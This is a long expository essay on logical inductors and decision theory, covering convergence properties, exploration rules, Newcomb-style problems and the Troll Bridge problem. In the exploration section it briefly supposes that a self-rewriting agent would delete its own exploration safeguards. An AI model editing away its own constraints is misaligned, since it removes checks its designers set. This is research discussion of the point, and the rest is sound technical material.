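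Every property of logical inductors that Garrabrant and colleagues prove follows from the fact that no trader can exploit them. For example, the price of each statement converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.50, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 10 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that PA disproves, and if two statements exclude each other, the limiting price of their disjunction is the sum of their limiting prices. If PA neither proves nor disproves a statement, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.

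Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve. A program that gives every statement a price of 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards, ends up with the right prices for theorems. A logical inductor's prices must also reflect patterns before the proofs appear. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down efficiently, even if their proofs are extremely long. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction, and compare it to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

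Provability induction works even when the general pattern can't be proved. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. PA can still prove it for each input n, because a proof can trace the program's steps on that input. The day-n price of "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" therefore approaches 1 as n grows. The sum of the prices of the three separate answers also approaches 1, even while nobody knows which answer is right.

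When a sequence of statements has no pattern that an efficient rule can find, the prices approach the frequency of true statements. Call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if PA proves or disproves each statement, and every efficient rule for selecting infinitely many of them, including rules that use the market's prices, selects true ones with long-run frequency p. If a program can write the statements down efficiently, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Let φₙ be the statement that the nth of these digits is a 7. Assuming no efficient rule predicts the digits, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.10 as n grows, although the price of each individual statement later approaches 0 or 1.

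The example uses such distant digits because efficient traders can calculate nearer ones. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in polynomial time, so the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 0 or 1, whichever is right, instead of 0.10.

### Prices for statements about prices

An agent that is part of its world also has to reason about itself. PA can describe the algorithm that sets the prices, so the market includes shares in statements about the market, such as "the price of φ on day n is between 0.60 and 0.70". If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of such statements, their prices approach 1 where they are true and 0 where they are false, except when the price being described is very close to one end of the range.

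This exception prevents paradoxes. For example, the nth statement in a sequence might be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 0.80. As n grows, that price approaches 0.80 and stays so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.80 it will fall on.

Löb's theorem implies that PA cannot prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, but a logical inductor's present prices show a weaker kind of trust in its future prices. Given that the price of φ will later be above 0.95, the inductor's current estimate that φ is true is at least about 0.95. Garrabrant and colleagues count cases very close to the threshold only partially, because the result would otherwise fail for the paradoxical statements.

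A similar result holds for PA's consistency, which PA can't prove. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The price of the general statement "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

### A column of cells

This example uses a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two nearest neighbours. A short program describes the starting row. If we write successive rows underneath each other, the states of one cell, x, form a column, and for each time t there is a statement "cell x is on at time t". If the cell is on 60% of the time and its column looks random, one might expect the prices of these statements to approach 0.60.

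In fact, the prices approach the correct answers. Computing cell x at time t takes t² updates, which is polynomial in t, so an efficient trader can do it. For each t, either "cell x is on at time t" or "cell x is off at time t" is a theorem, and a program can efficiently write down the true one. By provability induction, the price of that theorem on day t approaches 1 as t grows, however chaotic the automaton is. For t = 1,000, a proof that records all million updates has more than a million characters, so the deductive process would not reveal it by day 1,000, but a trader can do the updates on that day. Prices also approach the correct answers for Life, where the calculation takes about 4t³/3 updates.

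This doesn't provide a shortcut through the automaton, because the prices are right only if the market runs traders that calculate the cell. In the two-door example, the trillion updates are too many for the agent, but their number is the same each time, so the calculation counts as efficient. If a program can also generate each new starting row efficiently, the price of "the ten is behind the left door" eventually approaches 0 or 1 on each occasion, not the observed frequency of 0.90.

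Frequencies matter only if the questions get harder faster. Let the nth statement be "cell x is on at time 2ⁿ". The direct calculation now takes 4ⁿ updates, which is about a trillion on day 20 and grows faster than any polynomial in n. The theorems' guarantees then depend on the column.

If the cell is off at all of these times, and the starting row still has a short description, the price approaches 0. For example, if only the middle student in a row starts with a hat, the row stays symmetrical, so her two neighbours always match and she never wears a hat again. A trader could find this argument, but the price would approach 0 even if PA had no general proof.

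If the column has no such pattern and the statements are pseudorandom with frequency 0.60, the price approaches 0.60. In this case, a logical inductor does what the agent at the doors needed. However, the condition is hard to check. Seeing the cell on in 600 of the first thousand statements doesn't rule out an efficient rule for predicting it.

Some columns have no stable frequency. For example, a cell might stay on or off for longer and longer stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a similar case, in which statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of pi is even. If no efficient rule predicts the digits, the price still approaches 0.50. But after a billion true statements in a row, 0.50 looks much too low, and after the next long run of false ones it looks much too high.

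The update rule also restricts the prices. In the row of students, let a and b be the prices of hats on the two neighbours at some time, and let c be the price of a hat on the student between them at the next class. Since she wears one exactly if one of them does, every consistent world satisfies

c ≤ a + b, c ≥ a − b, c ≥ b − a and a + b + c ≤ 2,

if we replace each price with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". For any sequence of such triples that a program can write down efficiently, the prices come to satisfy these inequalities too, up to an error that shrinks to zero. If both neighbours have a price of 0.10, the price for the student between them can be at most about 0.20. But if both have a price of 0.50, every value of c from 0 to 1 is allowed. The rule then connects the prices without telling us anything about the next cell.

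Questions about all future times are harder still. If PA can't prove that cell x stays off for ever, the inductor's probability for "cell x is always off" has a limit below 1, even if its probability that the cell is on at each particular time approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method with coherent limits can become certain of every true generalisation by seeing more instances.

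Similarly, suppose that a Life pattern never dies out but PA can't prove this. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the pattern dies out eventually" has a limit above 0. Yet for any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "the pattern dies out within f(n) steps" approaches 0. An agent whose utility depends on a fixed number of steps would need only the second kind of probability.

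### How long the guarantees take

When a price approaches 0.60, it eventually stays within 0.01 of 0.60, but the theorems put no limit on how long this takes. It could take ten days or 10^100 days. If every price on day 23 were changed to 0, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor, because changing prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether a trader can gain without limit.

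The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about a single question on a single day. If an agent in Life has to decide once, and its utility depends on whether a certain cell is on after a million steps, the criterion doesn't ensure that the probability the inductor assigns to it today is sensible. The agent can put the question into a sequence, such as the states of that cell at other times, but the guarantee covers only the later members of the sequence, and the agent can't tell whether its question comes late enough.

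In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider probabilities of arithmetical statements in general. They conclude that probabilities one can compute only in the limit are "wholly unsatisfying", because no finite stage shows how far away the limit is, or whether it is higher or lower. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but the paper finds that this does not justify relying on such probabilities, since large-sample statistics gives guarantees about how quickly its estimates converge.

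Their main theorem is that no program can compute probabilities that give every theorem of PA a value of 1 and add up correctly for statements that exclude each other, so the difficulty is not specific to one algorithm. If a program could, another program could go through all statements in order and accept each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The accepted statements would form a consistent extension of PA that settles every statement and that a program can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

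Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction, but a logical inductor's limiting prices have both properties in the theorem, so no program can compute them. Therefore no program can take any statement and any margin of error and calculate a day after which the statement's price will stay within that margin of its limit. Useful bounds might still exist for narrower classes of statements, such as those about a cell at a particular time.

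### Whether an agent in the grid could use one

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Every day it has to run more traders and search for prices that suit all of them. The researchers mention that allowing only faster traders, such as those that run in about n² steps, would give a less capable inductor that takes less time.

With polynomial-time traders, however, the slowness is unavoidable, because no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. Suppose one could, and for each day n consider a statement that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 0.50. An efficient trader could compute each price and so work out whether the statement is true. By provability induction, the prices of the true statements would then approach 1 and those of the false ones would approach 0. This is a contradiction,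 since the true statements are by definition the ones priced below 0.50.

This affects which results about columns apply to an agent inside Life. Suppose such an agent runs a logical inductor and finishes day n of the market at step T of the grid. Its decision can depend on at most about 4T³/3 updates, so if T were polynomial in n, the inductor's running time would be too, which it isn't. T therefore has no polynomial limit, and neither does the time needed to compute a cell at a later step directly, so efficient traders can't in general calculate what the grid will look like after the agent decides. The agent's prices for statements about the later grid depend on patterns and frequencies, as they do for the column at times 2ⁿ.

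A logical inductor can give the agent probabilities for the two doors when a limited proof search finds nothing, but computing them may take far longer than running the row of cells. Defenders can reply that the logical induction criterion is a standard for good reasoning with limited time, and that a practical method might meet part of it, but they would need a separate argument to show that one does.

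In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduced a "reflective universal inductor", which predicts what an agent will observe in a universe that may contain other predictors of the same kind. It isn't a faster logical inductor, because it predicts observations instead of assigning probabilities to theorems, and it depends on an oracle that gives universes access to the predictor's own predictions.

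### Whether the prices locate the agent

In the earlier proof about Life, the agent first had to show that a certain region of the grid runs its program. A logical inductor can partly replace this step. Suppose the agent makes many decisions, and for the nth one PA proves "the agent's program returns 10 exactly if this cell is on at this time". If an efficient program can list the cells and times, the inductor's prices for these statements approach 1. The agent doesn't have to find the proofs, and the argument doesn't require a general theorem in PA about computers made of gliders.

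But a high price for such a statement doesn't mean the region runs the agent. The statement would also get a high price if the region held a glider gun that happened to send the right signal every time, just as that gun would pass the output test for copies. The agent can therefore use the prices to learn which signals match its decisions, but not which signals depend on them.

Some researchers who build on logical induction now want to define actions through a predictor's beliefs about itself. They propose that if a predictor's beliefs control something in the world, it can learn that certain events happen whenever it expects them, and these events are its actions. In Life, the agent would identify its output with the cells whose states follow its own prices. But the definition also includes cells that the agent merely predicts well, since those are on whenever it expects them to be. The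 definition needs a further condition to separate controlling a cell from predicting it.

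## Choosing by a logical inductor's conditional expectations

A logical inductor can assign a probability to "the ten is behind the left door", but an agent also needs a rule for choosing an action based on such probabilities. The obvious candidate is the evidential rule, which uses the inductor's current prices to calculate the expected utility of each action conditional on taking it, then chooses the action with the highest.

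The market sells shares only in statements, so expected utilities have to be computed from the prices of statements. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation of U on day n is the average price of the n statements "U is above 0", "U is above 1/n", and so on up to "U is above (n − 1)/n". If U is 0.5 and the prices reflect this by day 10, the first five of the ten statements cost 1 and the other five cost 0, so the average is 0.5.

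An expectation conditional on an action averages conditional probabilities instead. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. On an early day, "φ and ψ" may have a higher price than ψ alone, so the definition caps the result at 1. By convention, it also sets the result to 1 when the price of ψ is 0.

### Contracts that depend on the action

A trader who disagrees with a conditional probability can bet against it with two ordinary trades. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs 20 cents and "the agent takes the ten and U = 1" costs 5 cents, so that the probability of U = 1 given the ten is 0.25. A trader who finds this too low buys one share of the longer statement for 5 cents and sells a quarter of a share of the shorter one, also for 5 cents. There are three possible results:

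- The agent takes the ten and U = 1. The trader receives $1 and owes 25 cents, a gain of 75 cents.
- The agent takes the ten and U is not 1. The trader receives nothing and owes 25 cents.
- The agent takes the five. Both statements are false, and the trader neither gains nor loses.

The two trades together amount to buying a share in "U = 1" for 25 cents under a conditional contract, which is cancelled if the agent takes the five. Eisenstat mentions in the comments on Garrabrant's 2017 post that one can build such contracts from the usual bets.

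The contract has to be void when its condition fails, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes the ten shouldn't make or lose money when the agent takes the five. But if the agent never takes the ten, every contract about the ten is void, and nobody loses money by being wrong about it.

### How the agent keeps taking the five

Garrabrant uses this to construct an agent that makes the wrong choice indefinitely. On day n, the agent Aₙ takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10. The five is therefore worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent takes the five if

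Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10),

where Eₙ stands for the inductor's expectation on day n, and otherwise it takes the ten. One would like to prove that the agent ends up taking the ten, but there is a logical inductor with which it ends up taking the five.

This inductor works much like the one in the earlier algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money. That trader spends its money on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of the five near 0.5 and that of the ten near 0. Each day then goes as follows:

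1. The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes the five.
2. Its utility is 0.5. The rich trader's contracts about the five were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
3. Its contracts about the ten are void, so it loses nothing on those either.
4. The next day it still has all its money and does the same again.

Other traders may know that the ten is worth 1, and they can buy contracts that pay out if it is. These contracts are also void, so the well-informed traders never earn enough to outbid the rich one. This doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, which forbids only unlimited profit at limited risk, because no trader profits here.

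The argument assumes that the deductive process reveals each day's action and utility before the next day's trading. If the process takes longer, the rich trader can bet only on days that are far enough apart, and the agent takes the five on those days.

This is consistent with provability induction. "Aₙ = 10 implies Uₙ = 1" is a theorem for every n, so its price on day n approaches 1. But the implication is also true whenever Aₙ = 5, and the price of "Aₙ = 5" approaches 1 as well. Suppose that on some day "Aₙ = 10" has price 0.001 and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" has price 0.00001. If the prices obey the laws of probability, the implication has price 1 − 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.99901, close to the correct value of 1. Yet the conditional probability of Uₙ = 1 given Aₙ = 10, which should also be 1, is only 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01. The material conditional caused the same problem for an agent with true beliefs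 about actions it did not take.

The forum post *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that the difficulty arises even when the probability is above zero. Dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the prices, so estimates conditional on an unlikely event are generally worse than those conditional on a likely one. In the example, the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" is too low by 0.00099, and dividing by 0.001 turns this into an error of 0.99.

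With a different distribution of wealth among the traders, the agent might well take the ten. Both markets satisfy the criterion, so satisfying it isn't enough to make an agent choose well. A reader asked whether a single trader with most of the money was representative of the underlying difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider something like the worst case. He thought one could expect problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

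The same reader suggested giving money to traders who bet on every action, so that the market would always assign each action at least a small probability. Eisenstat did not see how this would help. The rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the ten, so a small probability on that action does not affect the trader's wealth.

### When proofs fix the prices

Eisenstat repaired this example differently, by requiring the inductor to be propositionally consistent. This means that each day's prices obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" exactly, instead of only in the limit. The inductor must also give a price of exactly 1 to every statement the deductive process has already proved.

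"Aₙ = 10 implies Uₙ = 1" follows immediately from the definition of Uₙ, so its proof is available early and its price is exactly 1. "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ ≠ 1" must then cost exactly 0. If "Aₙ = 10" costs 0.001, so does "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1", and the conditional probability is 1. However much money the rich trader has, it can't move this ratio. As long as the price of "Aₙ = 10" is above 0, the agent expects 1 from the ten and 0.5 from the five, and takes the ten. (Whether the repaired inductor can also handle Troll Bridge is a separate matter.)

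The repair requires a proof of what each action leads to, which an agent in front of the two doors doesn't have. Suppose it faces the doors every day, and the rows of cells are so hard to compute that the price of "the ten is behind the left door" approaches 0.90. The agent can prove that the left door yields 10 if the ten is there and 5 if it isn't. That proof doesn't prevent a rich trader from holding the probability that the ten is on the left, *given that the agent opens the left door*, at 0.

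The agent then expects $5 from the left door and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.50 dollars from the right one. It opens the right door every day, so the contracts about the left door are void. These prices are propositionally consistent. If "the agent opens the left door" is priced at 0.001, the overall probability that the ten is on the left can still be 0.90, because nearly all of that probability belongs to cases in which the agent opens the right door. The agent may learn every evening where the ten was, and on nine days out of ten it was on the left. These observations don't count against a claim about days when the agent opens the left door, because there are no such days, so it keeps passing up a door worth $9.50 on average.

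Eisenstat doubts that ideas from modal UDT would carry over to problems like this, where the proofs do not establish the agent's utility. If no proof connects the left door to its usual contents, the rich trader can lose money on its bets about that door only on a day when the agent opens it.

### Taking each action now and then

The most direct way to get such days is to make the agent try each action occasionally. Garrabrant chooses a small number ε, such as 0.01, and has the agent apply these rules in order:

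1. If the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below ε, take the five.
2. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" is below ε, take the ten.
3. Otherwise, compare the conditional expectations as before.

The first two rules make the agent explore. Garrabrant describes the chicken rule as the analogous fix for proof-based agents. But if PA is sound, the chicken rule works without ever being triggered, whereas exploration has to actually happen because the market learns from the results.

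Whenever the agent explores by taking the ten, the contracts about the ten are valid. The rich trader, who sold them at a price near 0, must pay 1 on each, and the buyers make large profits. If this went on forever, the buyers would exploit the market, so the expected utility of the ten can't stay near 0. As a result, the share of days on which the agent has taken the five falls to about ε or less again and again, though the result does not show that it stays there.

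### Predicting one's own choice

The exploring agent is a deterministic program whose trials come from its inability to predict itself. The simplest such program checks the inductor's price for "I will go left", goes left if that price is below 0.50, and goes right otherwise.

The statement "I will go left" is then true exactly when its own price is below 0.50, like the paradoxical statements described earlier, so its price approaches 0.50. If the threshold is p instead, the price approaches p. The first exploration rule is the case p = ε.

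The inductor therefore learns how often the program goes left but not what it will do next. The share of left turns must come arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, both over all days and over any easily computed selection of them, but unlike a fair coin's share of heads, it need not converge. The program could go left on every day of some very long period.

Also, the program is unpredictable only to those with no more computing power than the inductor. Someone with enough time to compute the exact price on day n can see which side of 0.50 it falls on, and so knows what the program does.

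In a small game, an inductor's predictions about an agent and the agent's choice can determine each other. Going left always wins, and going right wins half the time. A program that only compares the market's estimates of the two chances of winning may go right forever, because the market can keep its estimate for left at 0. If the program also explores, it goes left on all but about a fraction ε of days.

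Another version of the program does not compare actions at all. It supposes that it has won, asks the inductor which way it probably went, and copies the answer as its own probability of going left. If the inductor expects it to go left with probability p, the answer is

p/(p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

Since p is a prediction of the choice the program is about to make, p has to equal 2p/(1 + p) once the inductor has learned how the program works. The program therefore doesn't improve gradually over many days, with p rising from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. The only solutions are p = 0 and p = 1. Exploration rules out p = 0 and limits p = 1 to 1 − ε, so this program ends up behaving like the one that compares the actions.

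With ε fixed at 0.01, an agent goes on making the worse choice one time in a hundred for ever. It would be better to explore less and less, but setting ε to 1/n on day n is not safe. Consider only days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A trader can keep the price of "the agent takes the ten" just above 1/n on these days by buying shares, all of which turn out to be worthless. Even if this requires a thousand shares each time, the total cost is about

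1,000 × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) ≈ 111 dollars.

A trader with that much money can do this forever. The agent never takes the ten by exploring on those days, so the rich trader from the original example can make it take the five each time. Any other exploration rate that falls to zero and is quick to compute has the same weakness, because one can choose days that are even further apart. Some more complicated agents avoid this weakness by exploring infinitely often within every easily computed set of days, while the overall share of days on which they explore still falls to zero.

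### The price of a trial

An agent that has to try every action will try some bad ones. Garrabrant notes that even a small probability of a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If each decision independently had a 1% chance of being a trial, the chance of at least one trial in a hundred decisions would be about 63%.

*Musings on Exploration* describes actions that nobody should try even once, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards close to the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. In a world with irreversible traps, an agent that never stops exploring is certain to fall into one. Garrabrant's examples can't represent such traps because each day has its own utility and a bad day has no effect on the next.

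The post argues that an agent should explore only when it thinks the action probably isn't a trap and expects the information to be worth more, over the whole period it cares about, than what it loses by trying the action. AIXI, an idealised agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment, already works like this. But it has a similar weakness to Garrabrant's agent. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found that if AIXI's starting probabilities strongly favour a world where every departure from some fixed list of actions leads to hell, it follows the list for ever and never finds out that the threat is false. The starting probabilities have the same effect on AIXI as the rich trader has on Garrabrant's agent. The post proposes that the agent defer to a human early on, whenever it suspects a trap.

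The post also predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration rules. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that understood the rules' purpose would have a reason to keep them.

A similar dispute arose in the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, another post from 2018. One participant called exploration a hack and thought that an agent should be able to rely on the uncertainty it already has, because it hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any of its options. Another asked why, in that case, nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits explore. (In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs.) The first participant answered that the gambler explores early to choose better later, whereas an agent that decides only once would explore just to give its conditional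 expectations a meaning. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't provide another way to give them a meaning. The post's author agreed that exploration is a hack but was content to rely on it for the time being.

### Exploring into an action and choosing it

Garrabrant considers a different problem more serious than the danger. An exploring agent may take the five because it expects more from doing so or because one of the first two rules requires it. These cases can differ in how long the agent takes to decide and, more importantly, in how well others can predict what it does. So what the agent learns from its trials may not hold for its ordinary choices.

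To show this, he keeps the exploring agent and changes its utility to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5))/1000,

where Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the inductor's own price for "the agent takes the five". The agent gets a little for taking the ten and much more if the inductor expects it to take the five. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that has exactly the same information and computing power as the agent. With ε = 0.01, the possible results are as follows.

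| What the agent usually takes | Price of "takes the five" | Utility when it takes the five | Utility when it takes the ten | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 | about 0.104 |
| The ten | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 | about 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the five does more than nine times as well as one that usually takes the ten. However, in each row of the table the ten is worth 0.005 more than the five. The inductor can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so the price is the same whether or not it explores, and the agent learns from comparisons within a row. An agent that begins by usually taking the five gets 0.109 from its rare tens and 0.104 from its fives. Its conditional expectation for the ten rises above that for the five, and it switches. The price of "takes the five" then falls to 0.01, and the agent's utility falls to 0.011.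 Taking the five while exploring now yields only 0.006, so the agent doesn't switch back.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3, suppose both usually cooperate, the opponent with probability 0.99. The agent gets 1.98 on average when it cooperates and 2.98 when it defects to explore, because the opponent didn't predict the defection. The agent therefore learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with about 1. At every stage, the two players' moves look independent in the agent's trials.

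A causal decision theorist could say that the agent is right in both cases, since on any particular day the prediction is fixed and the ten adds 0.005. But anyone who accepts this doesn't need the evidential rule, which was attractive because it accounts for connections between a choice and a prediction. The agent here uses conditional expectations and still reasons like the causal player who defects against its own twin.

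The result also depends on the predictor being no stronger than the agent. Suppose the formula replaces the inductor's price with the predictions of a much more powerful predictor that foresees every trial. Taking the five during exploration then yields (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 and taking the ten yields 10/1000 = 0.010, so the agent learns to take the five. Garrabrant points out that a powerful predictor removes this difficulty, but his second obstacle, which concerns facts the agent already knows, remains.

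The flaw, according to *Predictable Exploration* (2017), is that exploration tells an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem and in games it needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. A commenter described exploration as a way of cutting links. If the agent does the opposite of whatever anyone at its own level predicts, their predictions can no longer track its choices, and whatever still varies with its action must be an effect of it. But this also cuts links that the agent would like to keep, such as the one between its cooperation and a partner's expectation that it will cooperate.

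The agent could instead explore on a schedule that others can foresee. But if the inductor can foresee it too, the agent knows each day which action it will take, and its expectations for the other actions become unreliable again. Predictable trials also mislead the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an opponent who sees that the agent is about to cooperate unconditionally can defect.

The post therefore proposes that the agent explore among policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than the agent assigns to its opponent cooperating. An opponent that sees the agent using NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, and the agent could learn from this that NicerBot gets good results. The post identifies two problems with this plan. Agents that use a logical inductor with the evidential or the causal rule would still defect against NicerBot,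 and a cleverer opponent might deliberately defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy.

The post has the agent choose its policy using prices from an earlier day of the market, so that it can't foresee its own trials, although opponents who run the market for longer can. The agent then applies the policy using the later prices. This only works if the early prices are good enough for choosing a policy, and the post gives no precise account of when they are. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that if the agent explores using an early stage of the inductor, the later stages can determine which action it will take, so conditioning on any other action is as problematic as it was at the start.

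### What a pattern can learn from others like it

An agent in Life is a deterministic pattern, but it could still explore by taking actions it cannot predict. This would be risky, since a single misdirected glider could destroy it. The agent might also have only one decision to make, with no earlier decisions on which to experiment.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that such an agent could learn mostly from others. In Garrabrant's examples, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on can be separate agents of increasing size, each facing its own version of the problem, rather than one agent on successive days. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ and see what happens when the smaller agent takes the ten. Similarly, the pattern in Life could run small grids with small versions of itself, in which a collision does no lasting harm. As the post's author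 replied, this doesn't reduce the total amount of exploration. There must always be further agents in the sequence that explore, and any particular agent could be one of them.

The method also requires a sequence of cases that includes the pattern's own case and that a program can write down efficiently. Life's rule doesn't specify which smaller patterns count as versions of the agent, just as it doesn't specify which regions run the agent's program.

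Suppose that the pattern can send a glider along an upper or a lower path, and that no similar pattern, large or small, has ever used the lower one. The pattern may have seen glider guns send many gliders along the lower path, and the inductor may predict very accurately what happens to them. But every contract about what follows when such a pattern chooses the lower path has been void. The market can therefore predict that some debris will be in the way whenever such a pattern chooses that path, just as it could predict that the ten moves to the right whenever the agent opens the left door.

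A short proof would rule this out. If all the cells near the lower path are dead, the limit on how fast influences travel gives an easy proof that the glider arrives, whoever sent it. If what happens at the path's end determines the utility, an inductor with Eisenstat's two properties then has the right conditional expectation without any trial, provided that it doesn't assign price 0 to the agent's choosing the path. In a crowded part of the grid, where the agent can't find such a proof, the logical induction criterion places no useful limit on the agent's expectation for the lower path until some pattern like the agent has tried it.

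## The Troll Bridge problem for proofs and for logical inductors

A proof can give an agent the right expectation for an action it has never tried, as with the glider on the empty path. But in the Troll Bridge problem, a valid proof leads to an expectation that looks absurd. Demski presents the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019), crediting the results to Eisenstat and, with less certainty, the story to Benson-Tilsen.

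An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion. In the pure-logic version, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent, so the utilities are:

- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent;
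- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent;
- 0 if the agent does not cross.

If PA is consistent, as most people believe, every agent that crosses gets 10.

### Why a proof-based agent refuses

Let the agent be modal UDT with ranked outcomes 10, 0 and −10. For each outcome, it checks crossing before not crossing, and by default it does not cross. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U() = −10".

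1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0.
3. Either proof conflicts with C, so together they prove that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves that crossing yields 10, because a false premise implies anything. The agent crosses whenever such a proof exists, and PA can verify this, so PA proves that the agent crosses. With step 3, this makes PA inconsistent.
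5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.
7. The agent finds that crossing provably yields −10 and not crossing provably yields 0. If PA is sound, it proves nothing better about either action, so the agent does not cross.

Demski's post leaves out step 4, which readers supplied in the comments. Another reader noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem inside the assumption that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The version above avoids this by first assuming that C is provable.

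Demski finds it crazy that the agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure what would happen. The agent also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by walking across a bridge. He doesn't object to its refusal to cross, since a proof-based agent can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

One reader pointed out that the proof fails if the agent's default is to cross. Demski replied that one could change the troll so that it also acts whenever the agent falls back on its default, though he had not checked the new proof in detail. He added that an agent whose good sense depends on its default action is worrying in any case.

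He argues that the problem arises because proof-based decision theory is a version of evidential decision theory. In both, the agent adds an action to what it knows and works out what follows, as if it had observed itself acting. He compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of bad logic, just as an evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion.

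### An agent that could take the risk

An agent with probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks PA is very probably consistent, it should be able to cross as a calculated risk. Demski tests this with an agent that gives every refutable statement probability 0 and every provable one probability 1. It applies these rules in order:

1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
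2. If the probability of not crossing is 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if rule 1 makes the agent cross.

Suppose again that C is provable and that the agent crosses. Given C, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't have crossed because of rule 3. It must have used rule 1, so the troll blows up the bridge. C is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent becomes certain of C and refuses to cross.

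The size of the loss makes no difference to the agent's decision. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10, crossing would be better unless the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999%. The agent would still refuse to cross, because it never weighs the two outcomes against each other. Demski calls this an outright mistake, which he did not say of the proof-based agent's decision.

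Sauer commented that an agent that handles logical uncertainty reasonably would cross, since it would be confident, but not certain, of its own consistency. Demski answered that uncertainty does not help, because even an uncertain agent has to believe C completely once it sees the proof of C. A later commenter objected that an agent with limited time might never see the proof, and that Löb's theorem may not apply if "provable" means "provable within the agent's limits". Demski referred to Critch's version of the theorem for limited reasoners, but granted that the argument then needs further assumptions, since a limited search may miss the proof.

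### Crossing safely until the proof turns up

Demski counts trying the bridge as an experiment as another bad reason for crossing, because an agent that explores isn't acting on the belief that crossing is a good idea. He also sees a gradual transition from the chicken rule to exploration. An agent may take an action because it has proved that it won't, because the action has probability 0, because its probability is below ε, or at random with probability ε.

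*Musings on Exploration* gives a version of the problem for logical inductors. Not crossing the bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 1, but if the agent crosses in order to explore, the troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0.

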